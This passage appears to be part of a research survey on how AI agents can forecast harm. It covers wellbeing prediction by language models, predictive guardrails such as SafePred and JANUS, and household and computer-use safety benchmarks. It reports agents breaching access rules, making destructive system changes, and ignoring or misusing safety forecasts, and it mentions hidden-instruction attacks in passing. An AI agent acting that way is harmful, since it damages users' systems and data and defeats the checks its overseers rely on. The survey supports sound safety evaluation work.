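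The models are also very old now, but researchers still use the idea. *Beyond Reactive Safety* (2025) simulates consequences further ahead and uses them to refine the training reward. It reports an average win rate of over 70% against the strongest competing method on several safety tests. Other researchers have given text forecasts to agents that operate computers.

### How well do models predict wellbeing?

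The most direct test compares a model's predictions with what people report about themselves. *Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being* (Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues, 2025) did this for 1,000 people from each of 64 countries in the World Values Survey. It gave four language models each person's age, income, health, country and other answers, and asked them to predict the person's life satisfaction from 0 to 10. The study later appeared in a journal as *Simulating human well-being with large language models*.

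The language models' average error was between 1.57 and 1.80 points. An ordinary linear regression, which predicts using a weighted sum of the survey answers, had an average error of 1.37. The regression had the advantage of being fitted to 80% of the survey and tested on the rest, while the language models received no such training. Still, anyone with survey data could get the better prediction with very little computation. According to Pataranutaporn and colleagues, a difference of 0.4 points is comparable to the effect of unemployment or marriage.

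The errors were larger for some groups:

- **The least satisfied.** Errors were largest for people who rated their lives at 4 or below. The regression had the same weakness, as cautious predictors tend to, but it was more pronounced in the language models.
- **People in poorer and less connected countries.** Errors that could be traced to people's individual circumstances were larger where incomes, human development and internet use were low, and where inequality was high.
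- **People in countries with unusual levels of satisfaction.** After adjustment for individual circumstances, real differences from the United States ranged from −2.1 to +1.0 points. The models mostly kept them between −0.5 and +0.5. They rated people in Ethiopia and Zimbabwe too high and people in Mexico and Colombia too low.

An agent needs to predict the change in someone's wellbeing more than its level, so some of these errors may be harmless. If the model rates everyone in Ethiopia two points too high both before and after an action, the difference is still correct. But the models also gave the wrong weight to particular circumstances, and those errors don't cancel. They underestimated the importance of income, especially in poorer countries, where it matters more to satisfaction. An agent that relied on them might conclude that a small fee would hardly bother a poor family. They also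 underestimated the importance of feeling free to run one's own life, so the agent might make decisions for people too readily. The survey does not prove that taking away someone's freedom lowers her satisfaction by as much as the regression implies, but it doesn't support the models' lower figure either.

Pataranutaporn and colleagues suspected that the models were relying on similarities in wording. To test this, they gave the models fabricated research papers linking one absurd habit, such as listening to unicorn voices, to higher satisfaction and another, such as having a dinosaur companion, to lower satisfaction. They then asked the models for predictions about habits worded somewhere in between, such as hearing messages from mythical beings. Three models' predictions shifted gradually with the wording, although the papers contained nothing about these habits. Claude 3.5 Haiku's predictions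 did not differ significantly from those it made without the papers.

Correcting the models with facts helped only partly. When the researchers told Claude that average satisfaction in sub-Saharan Africa is typically lower than in most other regions, its errors for that region shrank but did not disappear, and its predictions for Latin America changed too. Larger and newer models may well do better, but the study can't show whether they do because all four models it tested were small or mid-sized ones from 2024 and 2025.

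Momentary feelings are hard to read as well. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, compared writers' labels for the emotions in their own texts with labels from other people and from language models. Both the people and the models had significant trouble matching the writers' labels. Human annotators did better when they were demographically similar to the writer. Giving the models the writer's demographic details improved their results only marginally.

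*What You Feel Is Not What They See* (2026) tested how well speech and language models predict speakers' reports of their own emotions, using a measure where 0 means no agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. Agreement was about 0 for how agitated or calm the speakers felt and about 0.3 for how pleasant or unpleasant they felt. The second figure rose to between 0.6 and 0.8 when the subject was personally significant to the speaker. This is encouraging because an agent most needs to be right about things that matter to people, but it would first have to know which subjects those are.

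### Asking real people

More information about the individual seems to help. *Position* (2025), which argues that social simulations are a promising research method, describes 1,052 simulated people, each based on an interview with a real person. The simulations predicted people's survey answers 85% as accurately as the people's own answers from two weeks earlier did. So if someone gives the same answer 80% of the time, her simulation would match her about 68% of the time. It might be reasonable for a household robot to interview a family it will serve for years, but less so for a robot to interview every passer-by.

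A cheaper option is to survey a sample of people and use their answers to correct the simulation for everyone else. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) calls this statistical calibration and distinguishes it from rules of thumb for making simulated answers more realistic, which have no formal guarantees. Suppose a city wants to know how 10,000 residents would feel about deliveries at night, and their simulated answers average 6 out of 10. The city then asks 200 randomly chosen residents, whose simulated answers also average 6 but whose real answers average 4.5. In the simplest version, the city subtracts the difference of 1.5 from its estimate for all residents. This corrects the average but doesn't identify the individuals who would be more affected, such as light sleepers.

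### Learning wellbeing from videos

Before researchers could simply question a language model, they trained wellbeing predictors on human ratings. Mazeika, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *How Would The Viewer Feel?*, built two datasets from short, silent videos. For the first, with 61,046 videos, about 13 people per video selected the emotions it evoked from a list of 27 and rated their intensity. For the second, with 26,670 videos, people judged which of two videos was more pleasant. A model learned to give each video *x* a score *f*(*x*), so that the probability of video *j* being more pleasant than video *i* was

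$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(f(x_j)-f(x_i))}}$$

A difference of 2 points, for example, means a probability of 88%. The best model ranked 86.7% of pairs correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. It ordered whole lists of three or four videos correctly 44.6% of the time. On the first dataset, the best model's top emotion was among the viewers' top three for 68.9% of videos, compared with 35.7% for always answering "amusement".

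The 86.7% figure is inflated because the researchers kept a pair only if at least eight of nine people agreed on it. This filter makes the labels reliable but removes the cases where people disagree, which are the ones that make an agent's decisions difficult. Mazeika and colleagues warn that their annotators may not be representative and discourage using the data in deployed systems.

The ratings also describe the viewer's reaction. This suits a system that recommends videos, which is one intended use. But a robot that used such a score to judge its own actions might not count tripping someone up as harmful, because videos of people falling over are often funny.

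### Kindness as a training aim

Hewson (2024), in *Combining Theory of Mind and Kindness for Self-Supervised Human-AI Alignment*, wants concern for others to be what a model is trained to pursue. Hewson argues that human feedback shapes only outward behaviour, so a capable system might act kindly while pursuing something else. The proposed objective is to choose actions that maximise the future rewards of every individual *j* in the set *M* of those the model knows about:

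$$\max_{a}\;\sum_{j\in M}\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=t}^{\infty}\gamma^{\,k-t}R^{j}(a^{j}_{k})\right]$$

The model would have one module that learns to act from rewards and another that learns only to predict. In a conversation, it would write a reply, swap the name labels to take the other person's place, and predict that person's response. It would then estimate how rewarding the exchange was for them and train the acting module on that estimate. Separating the modules makes sense because rewarding the predictor for kindness could teach it to predict that everyone was happy.

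The whole method depends on $R^j$, and Hewson assumes that other people's rewards resemble the model's own. The same assumption put the cat on the charging plate, and it may be even less safe here. If a chatbot's own rewards came from human approval of its messages, it would assume that the user also wanted to write messages that raters approve of. A polite "thank you" would then look like a sign that the user was doing well, even if she had just bought the wrong television. Hewson acknowledges that the proposal has no experimental validation and doesn't yet explain how to infer other people's rewards. Hewson suggests using inverse reinforcement learning, which infers rewards from behaviour.

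### Could a simulated person suffer?

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom used the term "mind crime" for harm that an AI does to minds inside its own computations, for example by running conscious simulations of people to study their psychology and then deleting them. Eliezer Yudkowsky had worried in *Nonperson Predicates* (2008) that the most accurate model of a person might itself be a person, so an AI trying to predict exactly how someone would suffer could create a second sufferer. He proposed looking for a test that would never clear a program that was a person, even if it wrongly flagged some harmless programs. Present predictors need far less detail. Liang and colleagues' world model only has to determine whether a television has a certain feature, and linear regression, a weighted sum of survey answers that cannot suffer, predicted life satisfaction better than any of the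 four language models did. The lack of detail in present predictors doesn't settle whether a language model has experiences of its own while it writes a distressed character's lines. It would also be less reassuring if designers found that they could predict people's wellbeing well only by simulating them in much finer detail.

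## Predicting harm before a computer agent acts

Predicting what a click will do takes much less detail than simulating a person. Some language-model agents operate websites and desktop programs by reading the screen and clicking, typing or running commands. Such an agent can use a language model as its world model. The agent gives the model a text description of the screen and a proposed action, such as clicking "Delete account", and the model predicts what will happen next. The model has learned from its training text how websites and software usually respond, so nobody has to program the behaviour of each website.

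*SAFEPRED* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes how WebDreamer (2024) predicted future web pages and used the predictions to filter an agent's possible actions, so that the agent completed more tasks. This is ordinary model-based planning, because the predictions are used only to complete the task. The paper's own system, SafePred, is a predictive guardrail. It checks the predicted consequences of a proposed action for harm, and can warn against the action or block it before the agent carries it out.

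Many guardrails are meant to stop attackers, who may hide instructions to the agent in an email or web page. But an agent can also do damage when nobody is attacking it, because it doesn't foresee the effects of its actions.

### From a forecast to a new plan

Chen and colleagues observed a case in which an agent has to set up a computer to run a Python project. The careful way is to create a virtual environment, a separate Python installation for this project alone. If the project's instructions don't mention one, a weak agent may change the Python version of the whole system instead. The project then runs, and a guardrail that checks only the current step would probably classify the change as a harmless upgrade. But the package manager, which installs and updates software, and other essential services relied on the old version. They stop working, and the user may have to reinstall the system.

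SafePred tries to catch such mistakes in six steps:

1. Before the task, a language model turns written safety documents into a list of policies and merges duplicates. The list also includes a general policy that every action must serve the user's goal.
2. The agent proposes an action.
3. The world model receives the proposed action, a text outline of the screen, the task, the policies, the agent's current plan and its most recent steps (up to seven in the experiments).
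4. It writes two forecasts. The short-term one describes what will change on the screen. The long-term one describes whether the action will advance the task, create an obstacle that is hard to undo, or lead away from the goal.
5. It lists the policies that the action would violate and explains why. The list determines a risk score.
6. If the score is at or below a threshold, which is 0.7 in the published cases, the agent carries out the action. Otherwise the explanation and some advice go into the agent's instructions. The agent revises its plan and proposes another action, up to a fixed number of attempts.

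For the Python project, the short-term forecast might be that the new version installs and the code runs, and the long-term forecast that the package manager breaks. If a policy forbids damage to the system, the score rises above the threshold, and the advice would be to create a virtual environment.

Chen and colleagues chose to make the long-term forecast with a summary instead of a rollout. They argue that predictions made one screen at a time drift from what would really happen, and that a limited horizon can't cover risks that may arise at any later stage.

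SafePred uses written policies in place of a baseline and a wellbeing proxy, so a harm that no policy covers doesn't affect the score, even if the world model predicts it correctly. Chen and colleagues report that the system works less well when the policies are vague.

Two of their cases show how the score works. In one, an agent had to write and test a script that needed administrator rights. The world model predicted that the agent would type the word "password" when the computer asked for the user's password, and gave the action a risk of 0.8. After reading the advice, the agent stopped at the prompt and waited for the user. In the other case, an agent kept opening and closing the same bookmark dialog without making progress. This also scored 0.8, because it violated the policy about serving the user's goal. The score therefore doesn't distinguish dangerous actions from useless ones,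 which makes it a poor measure of harm but lets the guardrail help with the task too.

### Results on OS-Harm

Chen and colleagues tested SafePred on 100 tasks from OS-Harm, a benchmark that uses desktop programs such as browsers, spreadsheets and code editors. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, operated the computer, and Qwen3-Max made the forecasts. Another language model judged whether the agent had followed the policies and completed the task. Policy compliance rose from 87% to 99%, and task success from 22% to 35%.

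They classified 44 of the tasks as long-term risks. In these tasks an agent might, for example, leave a security hole in a program or change permissions in a way that causes trouble later. The other 56 are short-term risks and include attacks by hidden instructions. The published percentages correspond to these numbers of tasks:

| Tasks | Complied, no guardrail | Complied, SafePred | Completed, no guardrail | Completed, SafePred |
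|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-term risks (56) | 46 | 55 | 12 | 24 |
| Long-term risks (44) | 41 | 44 | 10 | 11 |
| All (100) | 87 | 99 | 22 | 35 |

The published success rate for long-term risks with SafePred is 35.0%, which doesn't fit the other figures. That rate would mean the agent completed 15.4 of the 44 long-term tasks, which isn't a whole number, and it is the same as the rate for all 100 tasks. If the agent completed 35 tasks in total and 24 of them were short-term, it completed 11 long-term tasks, or 25%.

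Most of the improvement came from the short-term tasks. On the 44 long-term risk tasks, the unguarded agent already complied in 93.2%, and SafePred added three compliant tasks and one completed task. These 44 also seem to be 22 tasks and a variant of each, so they provide less independent evidence than 44 separate tasks would. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that existing benchmarks mostly test for immediate violations and contain few delayed harms.

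SafePred was the only guardrail tested that improved compliance on the long-term tasks without making the agent complete fewer of them. A general safety warning in the agent's instructions also achieved full compliance, but the agent then completed only one of the 44 tasks. With HarmonyGuard, which judges the current step without forecasting, the agent complied in 41 and completed three.

It is harder to tell how much the long-term forecast contributed to this. Chen and colleagues removed one component at a time and compared the results on long-term risks with the full system's 35.0% success rate, which again appears to cover all tasks. Without the long-term forecast, the agent completed ten of the 44 tasks (22.7%), which is one fewer than the full system if the full system completed 11. The agent completed eight without the short-term forecast and seven without the advice after a blocked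 action.

SafePred nearly doubled the agent's use of tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes) and tripled the average running time. The choice of world model also mattered a lot. With other world models, compliance on the 100 tasks ranged from 92% to 98% and success from 19% to 38%. Chen and colleagues also trained a small model, SafePred-8B, on about 1,400 forecasts by larger models. With SafePred-8B, the agent complied in 94% of tasks and completed 23%, only one more task than without any guardrail.

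### Three degrees of reliance on forecasts

Zhao and colleagues ran a more demanding test of SafePred's approach, comparing optional forecasts with a gate. Each of four newer models served as both the agent and its own world model, and also ran without forecasts as a baseline. In the optional condition, agents received forecasts only on request, while the gate checked every eligible action and every replacement for a blocked action.

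The first environment, HarnessAudit, consists of digital office work such as filing a report or handling a complaint. Its safety score falls when the agent uses tools or data it has no right to use, or passes information to the wrong place. Its completion score includes partial credit for unfinished work. Both scores run from 0 to 100.

| Agent | Safety: none | Safety: optional | Safety: gate | Completion: none | Completion: optional | Completion: gate |
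|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 | 73.4 | 85.1 | 83.6 | 84.4 | 82.4 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 | 70.1 | 72.2 | 88.1 | 88.2 | 88.2 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 | 62.5 | 74.5 | 85.7 | 84.2 | 77.3 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 | 75.1 | 78.3 | 89.8 | 83.3 | 85.2 |

The second environment, IS-Bench, simulates household tasks with hazards in them. These are the percentages of tasks that each agent completed, and that it completed with confirmed safety:

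| Agent | Safely completed: none | Safely completed: optional | Safely completed: gate | Completed: none | Completed: optional | Completed: gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 23.0 | 24.2 | 22.4 | 77.6 | 77.6 | 77.6 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 20.4 | 20.0 | 33.0 | 96.2 | 96.8 | 92.6 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 28.3 | 28.9 | 21.2 | 98.7 | 96.6 | 94.2 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 27.5 | 22.0 | 26.0 | 97.5 | 95.0 | 94.0 |

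Three of the agents completed nearly every household task, but none completed more than a third with confirmed safety under any condition. Even without the tasks whose safety checks gave no clear result, the highest rate of safe completion is 44%.

Some of the differences between conditions are probably due to chance. GPT-5.6-Terra never requested a forecast in the household tasks, yet its rate of safe completion was 5.5 points lower when forecasts were available. The content of the forecasts can't have caused this, because the model received none. For the office tasks, Zhao and colleagues report three separate safety scores for Qwen without forecasts: 76.8, 77.4 and 78.8. The gate's gains for GLM and Qwen are much larger than this 2-point spread, but Gemini's gain is not.

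The optional forecasts had little effect partly because the agents seldom asked for them. Agents consulted the world model at least once in 25% to 47% of runs on the office tasks, and in at most 16% of runs on the household tasks. When they did consult it on an office task, they changed their next action in 88% to 95% of recorded cases. But the recorded rate of correcting an unsafe action to a safe one was 0% to 20%.

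Zhao and colleagues found that some agents treated a favourable forecast as confirmation of their existing plans. One agent had prepared a report for a regulator and asked for a forecast because filing it would be irreversible. The world model predicted no violation, and the agent filed the report. The benchmark then recorded a breach of an access rule. Agents could also foresee some hazards without the world model's forecasts. One that had to clean an electric fan switched it off first.

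The gate multiplied the average number of tokens by 6.3 in the office tasks and by 3.2 in the household tasks. The world model has to reread the history and the policies at every check, and the agent has to write a new action whenever one is blocked.

### How an accurate forecaster can miss most risks

The accuracy of its forecasts limits how well the gate can work, so Zhao and colleagues tested seven models as forecasters on recorded runs. For each proposed action, the model had to predict whether that action and each of the following ones would break a safety rule. The predictions covered six actions in the office tasks and three in the household tasks.

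Many of the forecasters had high accuracy, the share of all predictions that are right, but low recall, the share of risky actions that are flagged. Accuracy was therefore a poor guide to how well they detected risk. For example, if 10 of 100 actions are risky and a forecaster correctly flags three of them with no false alarms, its accuracy is 93% but its recall is only 30%.

Recall also fell at longer horizons, though some models recovered at later steps. For several models, it dropped sharply after the first action while accuracy stayed fairly stable. Of the models Zhao and colleagues tested, Qwen-AgentWorld kept a comparatively stable recall in the office tasks when it predicted the later action directly. Its developers built it to predict what happens in agents' environments, which suggests that specialised training may help.

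The test may exaggerate the decline, because the forecaster has to predict the exact step at which harm occurs. Suppose an agent reads an internal report, drafts a public summary and then publishes it with people's personal details still in it. If the forecaster predicts the leak at the second step instead of the third, the test counts two errors, a false alarm and a miss. A guardrail that stopped the agent on this forecast would still have prevented the leak. The forecaster also has to predict both what the agent will do and how the computer will respond.

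Forecasting one step at a time did not reliably help. When Qwen3.5-27B had the full rules and forecast six actions ahead, this method was more accurate overall than predicting the later action directly, but it found fewer of the risks. Giving a forecaster the task's full rules could help it find more of the risks, even where it did not produce the highest accuracy.

### Irrelevant, inverted and verified forecasts

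Zhao and colleagues then altered the forecasts to test whether the gated agents used their content. In one version, they replaced the explanation with unrelated text, such as a remark that the workspace contains several folders. In the office tasks, Qwen's safety score rose from 85.1 with normal forecasts to 88.6, while its completion score fell from 82.4 to 71.9. GLM's scores changed in the same directions, and both of Gemini's scores fell.

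They conclude from results like these that the content of forecasts doesn't faithfully guide the agents' decisions. The test supports this only for the explanation, the numerical score and the advice, which were replaced with unrelated text. The system kept the original judgement of whether the action was risky, so the gate could still block actions on the basis of a real forecast. Qwen's result suggests that the block itself produced most of the gain in safety, while the explanation helped the agent find another way to complete its task. One could test whether the gate needs real forecasts at all by comparing it with a gate that blocks the same number of actions at random.

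Two other versions changed the judgement as well. In one, Zhao and colleagues inverted every forecast, so that actions predicted to be safe counted as risky and the reverse. In the other, a sandbox replaced the forecast: the system ran the action in a separate copy of the environment and checked the result against the safety rules. These are the safety and completion scores in the office tasks:

| Condition | Qwen: safety | Qwen: completion | Gemini: safety | Gemini: completion | GLM: safety | GLM: completion |
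|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No forecasts | 76.8 | 83.6 | 69.5 | 88.1 | 64.4 | 85.7 |
| Gate, normal forecasts | 85.1 | 82.4 | 72.2 | 88.2 | 74.5 | 77.3 |
| Gate, inverted forecasts | 90.1 | 13.7 | 100.0 | 4.7 | 87.4 | 19.8 |
| Gate, sandbox | 84.7 | 78.3 | 82.4 | 89.7 | 73.8 | 78.6 |

A gate that blocks safe actions and allows risky ones made Qwen safer, probably because most steps in office work are harmless, such as opening a file or looking up a name. The inverted gate blocks these steps and the agent's harmless alternatives until the agent runs out of attempts. The agent then rarely gets far enough to do damage. For example, it can't leak a customer file if the gate stopped it from opening the file. The safety score subtracts points for violations, so an agent that did nothing would score 100 for safety and close to 0 for completion. Gemini's scores were very close to these.

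A safety score is therefore hard to interpret without a completion score. The same was true of the vat agent, which could avoid breaking vats by never moving.

Gemini's safety score was about 10 points higher with the sandbox than with its own forecasts, and it completed slightly more work, so better forecasts would probably help it. Qwen and GLM did about as well with their own forecasts as with the sandbox. Neither source prevented all violations. A sandbox check covers one action at a time and only the rules for which a check exists, so an agent can still break a rule later.

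A correct warning can fail to prevent an unsafe action, as in one household case where an agent had to pour water from a kettle into a mug beside a live power strip. The gate blocked the action, and the world model generated advice to switch off the strip. The agent tried, but the simulated strip had no switch it could operate, so it proposed pouring again. This time the world model's risk score was 0.45, below the threshold of 0.7, although the strip was still live. The agent poured the water and failed both the safety check and the task. It didn't try moving the mug away from the strip, which might have solved the problem.

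### Agents with a perfect simulator

In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) ruled out bad forecasts as a possible explanation for failure by using an exact copy of the environment as the world model. An agent could try an action in the copy and see the result before deciding what to do in the real environment. The study tested nine image-reading models on four kinds of task: crossing a frozen lake without falling through, finding the way to a place, moving objects with a robot arm, and pushing boxes to their goals in the puzzle game Sokoban. It measured task success, not harm to others, but it shows how well agents use accurate forecasts.

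With access to the copy, two of the nine models improved by one or two percentage points, one stayed the same and six got worse by four to eight points. These are the results for four of them, averaged over all tasks:

| Agent | Runs in which it used the copy | Success without access | Success with access |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 21% | 47% | 48% |
| GPT-4o | 18% | 40% | 36% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | Over 99% | 35% | 27% |
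| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 22% | 37% | 33% |

The frozen lake is the task most like avoiding an irreversible harm. An agent that tried every step in the copy first and avoided those that ended in a hole should rarely fall. GPT-5's success rate on the lake rose from 77% to 89%, so the copy seems to have helped. Qwen2.5-VL-72B used the copy in two-thirds of its lake runs, but its success rate fell from 61% to 45%.

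Qian and colleagues also asked the models questions about pictures and let them use a video generator that could show how a scene would look after a change. GPT-5 never used it, and GPT-4o used it for 0.2% of the questions.

Qian and colleagues used GPT-4o to help sort the failures. Some agents kept simulating and replanning without making progress, and some misread the result. Others simulated only the action they already preferred, as Zhao and colleagues' agents did when they took a favourable forecast as confirmation. Qian and colleagues suggest that an agent should simulate several possibilities and compare them. For the Python project, it would forecast the results of both changing the system's Python version and creating a virtual environment. Only the first forecast would show the broken package manager.

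Agents that used the world model more succeeded less often. This doesn't prove that simulation hurt their performance, since an agent that is confused or has a hard task may both simulate more and fail more. When agents had to simulate before acting, their average success was lower on every task than when they had no simulator, which is stronger evidence that simulation hurt performance.

This is consistent with the benefit of Zhao and colleagues' gate, because a gate takes the final decision away from the agent. Qian and colleagues' agents had to simulate, but they interpreted the results themselves and could still carry out an action that had just failed in the copy. The models in Qian and colleagues' study are fairly old now, but Zhao and colleagues' newer agents also rarely asked for forecasts in the household tasks, so the reluctance hasn't disappeared.

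### Training a guard to use its own forecasts

Researchers have since tried to train models to forecast and judge harm instead of relying on instructions to a general model. *JANUS* (Xiong, Hao and colleagues, 2026) starts from a mistake much like the Python upgrade. An agent has set up a graphics program that calculates lighting and depends on a particular version of the graphics driver. Later, to train a machine-learning model, it plans to install a newer driver, which would break the lighting calculation. To detect the harm, a guard must remember the earlier task and connect it to the new one, because the update looks sensible when the new task is considered alone.

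JANUS trains one model both to forecast what will happen and to label how safe it is. The model first writes a short forecast of the agent's next actions and their results. It then uses the task, the steps so far and this forecast to label the situation as safe, unsafe or potentially unsafe. Only an "unsafe" label stops the agent.

The training data came from simulated runs, so no real computer was at risk. Some runs contained harmful requests or hidden instructions. In others, the agent made mistakes, such as acting on a false assumption, failing to ask for clarification, or sending a message it was only asked to draft. Another model, GPT-5.5, labelled 75,180 partial runs and summarised how each continued.

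During training, the reward for a forecast *S* is

$$r(S)=(1-\lambda)\,\text{Sim}(S,s)+\lambda\,u(S)$$

Here *s* is the summary of what actually happened, and Sim measures how closely the forecast matches it. The usefulness *u* is the average reward of eight judgements the model makes after reading the forecast, and each judgement's reward depends mainly on whether it is correct. Xiong and colleagues set λ to 0.5, so a forecast with a similarity of 0.6 and a usefulness of 0.8 gets a reward of 0.7. A forecast of the driver update would score high on similarity if it listed the right commands, but it would be more useful if it also mentioned that the lighting calculation will fail.

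The researchers tested the guard on an agent that runs on Qwen3-32B. Of their benchmarks, LPS-Bench comes closest to testing for delayed mistakes. It consists of long computer tasks, some with an attacker and some without, and the published results don't separate the two kinds. The next table shows how often the guard failed to prevent an unsafe outcome on LPS-Bench. The last column shows the completion of harmless tasks, which the researchers measured only on AgentDojo.

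| Guard | Unsafe outcomes, LPS-Bench | Harmless tasks completed, AgentDojo |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.2% | 68.0% |
| The same small model before JANUS training | 32.3% | 58.8% |
| Trained to judge without forecasting | 21.1% | 52.6% |
| Forecasting and judging trained separately | 48.4% | 63.9% |
| Full training, but no forecast in use | 16.3% | 55.7% |
| Full JANUS | 7.5% | 68.0% |
| JANUS with the true continuation supplied | 5.3% | 68.0% |

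The fourth row shows that when Xiong and colleagues trained the two skills separately, the guard did much worse on LPS-Bench than one that made no forecasts. This fits what Zhao and colleagues and Qian and colleagues found with untrained agents, that a forecast can be useless or even harmful if the system receiving it hasn't learned to use it. The last row suggests that perfect forecasts would add fairly little once the guard has learned to use forecasts.

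The low rate of unsafe outcomes is harder to interpret, because a guard that blocked everything would score 0% on LPS-Bench. The AgentDojo results are somewhat reassuring because the full guard didn't reduce completion there, but AgentDojo's harmless tasks may be easier to recognise as harmless than long plans with hidden dependencies. The balance between safety and task completion also depends on the settings. With λ at 0.75, the average rate of unsafe outcomes over three benchmarks fell from 7.2% to 3.4%, but the agent completed only 46.4% of the harmless tasks. Xiong and colleagues trained and tested each version once, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

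They also limited how much of each run the guard could see. When it saw only the first quarter, 49.8% of the LPS-Bench tasks ended badly, compared with 27.9% when it saw half and 7.5% when it saw everything up to the current step. Qwen3Guard, an ordinary guard that makes no forecasts, did better with the first quarter, with 33.2% ending badly. So most of JANUS's advantage on these tasks appears once the guard has seen more of the run. That may be early enough to stop a driver update, which the guard can block just before the agent installs it. A block that late is less useful if the agent has already spent hours on a plan that can only end badly.

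*DreamGuard* (2026) instead uses a world model like that of the Dreamer agents, which compresses the history into an internal code and predicts how a proposed action would change that code. The model is first trained to predict how runs develop. It is then trained on risk labels to estimate from the code both the immediate hazard of an action and the risk that has built up over the run. The labels help the model keep information about danger that a model trained only on task rewards could drop, though it may still drop information about harms that the labels don't cover. The model also doesn't write out its forecasts, so the agent can't misread them, but people can't check them either.

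SeerGuard, another system from 2026, protects agents that operate mobile phones. According to Zhao and colleagues, it screens the user's instruction before the agent starts, then checks individual actions by describing the next screen in words and assessing its risk. Screening the instruction can catch a harmful request, but it would do little to catch the driver update, because "train this model" is a harmless instruction. The check on individual actions would have to catch it instead. If the next screen shows only that the installation succeeded, the guard also needs some record of the earlier task to detect the problem.

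JANUS depends on such a record too. Xiong and colleagues cut the history of each run to at most 6,000 characters during training, or two to three pages. If the same limit applied in use and the agent had set up the lighting program that morning, the guard might no longer have a record of it when the agent proposed the new driver.

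## Which harms can be foreseen and which cannot

A guard with no record of the lighting program cannot predict that a new driver will break it, however much it knows about drivers. Other harms also depend on particular pieces of knowledge, which differ from one kind of harm to the next:

| Kind of harm | Example | What the model must contain |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate injury | A robot arm swings into a cook reaching for a pan | Where her arm will be in the next second |
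| Irreversible loss | An agent saves a report over an older one | That the older report exists and has no other copy |
| Using up what others need | A cleaning robot drains the hot water before a family's baths | Who will need hot water, and when |
| Delayed damage | A robot cooks dinner and leaves the stove on | What continues to happen after the task ends |
| Harm through inaction | A robot keeps dusting while a toddler heads for the stairs | What will happen to the child if the robot carries on, and how it could stop her |
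| False beliefs | A robot moves the plates while their owner is out | Where she last saw them |

Harm through inaction is especially easy to miss, because a measure that compares each action with doing nothing gives doing nothing a penalty of zero, even when the model correctly predicts that a child will fall unless the agent acts.

### Side effects on beliefs

*Epistemic Side Effects* (Klassen, Alamdari and McIlraith, 2023) defines an epistemic side effect as a change in someone's knowledge or beliefs that an agent causes but that its objective does not specify. The agent might say something false, do something that people misinterpret, or change the world while nobody is looking. True beliefs can also do harm, for example when they spoil a surprise party.

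Measures of physical change easily miss these effects. Relative reachability without discounting gives no penalty for moving the plates, as with the factory key.

An earlier method rewards an agent at the end of its task for the final state's value to others, V(*s′*), which depends only on that state. Klassen and colleagues replace this value with V(*h*, *s′*), where *h* is everything the other person has observed. Two identical kitchens can then have different values, because a person who saw the robot move the plates will find them faster than someone who has to search.

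They tested this in a small simulated kitchen with utensils in the corner cupboard and dishes in the right-hand one. A robot cooked a meal, put things away and left. A simulated human, who had not seen what the robot did and could not see inside closed cupboards, then came in. The table shows how many points the human lost because of the robot:

| Situation | Robot ignores the human | Robot assumes she sees everything | Robot considers what she has seen |
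|---|---|---|---|
| She wants the dishes | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| She wants the utensils | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| She wants the dishes and checks only one cupboard | Never finds them | 0 | 0 |
| The robot's path crosses a wet-floor sign | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| A cupboard contains expired food | 8 | 8 | 0 |

In the last two situations, the robot that assumed she could see everything did as badly as the one that ignored her. It knocked over the sign because, in its model, she could see the water without it. Taking her return into account did not help unless the robot also modeled what she could actually see.

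In these preliminary experiments, the researchers wrote the human's possible policies by hand. The method also penalises a false belief only if it lowers her return. In the expired-food case, the robot closed the cupboard so that she wouldn't see the food and eat it. That kept her healthy, but the same formula would reward a robot for hiding anything that might lead her to lower her own return. Klassen and colleagues want later systems to represent beliefs explicitly, which would allow a direct penalty for false ones.

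### What the tests cover

*IS-Bench* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) puts agents into 161 simulated household scenarios with 388 hazards, some of which arise partway through the task. For example, an agent that has to put an apple on a plate may open the cabinet and find the plate dirty. It gets credit only if it wipes the plate before putting the apple on it. About a quarter of the hazards require a precaution before a risky step, and the rest require action afterwards, such as turning off the stove.

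The highest rates of safe completion were:

| Help given to the agent | Best agent | Completed | Completed safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| A general reminder about safety | Gemini-2.5-Pro | 78.8% | 42.5% |
| An instruction to identify hazards first | Gemini-2.5-Pro | 75.0% | 52.5% |
| The exact safety conditions | GPT-4o | 76.3% | 67.5% |

These models are now old, but most IS-Bench runs by Zhao and colleagues' newer agents also fell short of confirmed safety.

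With only the general reminder, Gemini-2.5-Pro met 90.5% of the conditions that applied after a risky step, but only 30.3% of those that applied before one. Lu and colleagues suggest that an agent can work out what it must do afterward from the list of its past actions, whereas precautions depend more on looking closely at the scene. When they gave Gemini the exact conditions, it met 92.2% of them overall. Marking the objects in the images also raised the share of hazards that agents named in advance by 13.5 percentage points on average. Agents therefore seem to have more trouble noticing hazards than dealing with them.

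*OSGuard* (Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan, 2026) tests guardrails on 324 single computer actions. The guardrail is given the user's instruction, the current screen and the proposed action, and must label the action allowed, unrelated to the task or unsafe. Gemini 3 Pro Preview did best, labeling 79.9% of the actions correctly. Its macro-F1, which averages performance over the three labels and penalizes both misses and false alarms, was 0.80 out of 1.

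OSGuard also has 45 complete tasks in which the instruction is harmless but the computer contains a trap. In one, a user wants to delete her YouTube history, and the researchers added two other websites with "youtube" in their addresses. On the 58 single actions taken from such tasks, no guardrail scored above 0.48 macro-F1. An agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 28 of the 45 tasks safely and 17 unsafely. With Gemini as its guardrail, it also completed 28 safely, while 15 ended unsafely and the guardrail stopped two.

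The two benchmarks cover rather different parts of the first table:

| Kind of harm | IS-Bench | OSGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate injury | Hazards such as electric shock, but no people moving about | No |
| Irreversible loss | Some, through fire or breakage | Yes, mainly lost files and data |
| Using up what others need | No | No |
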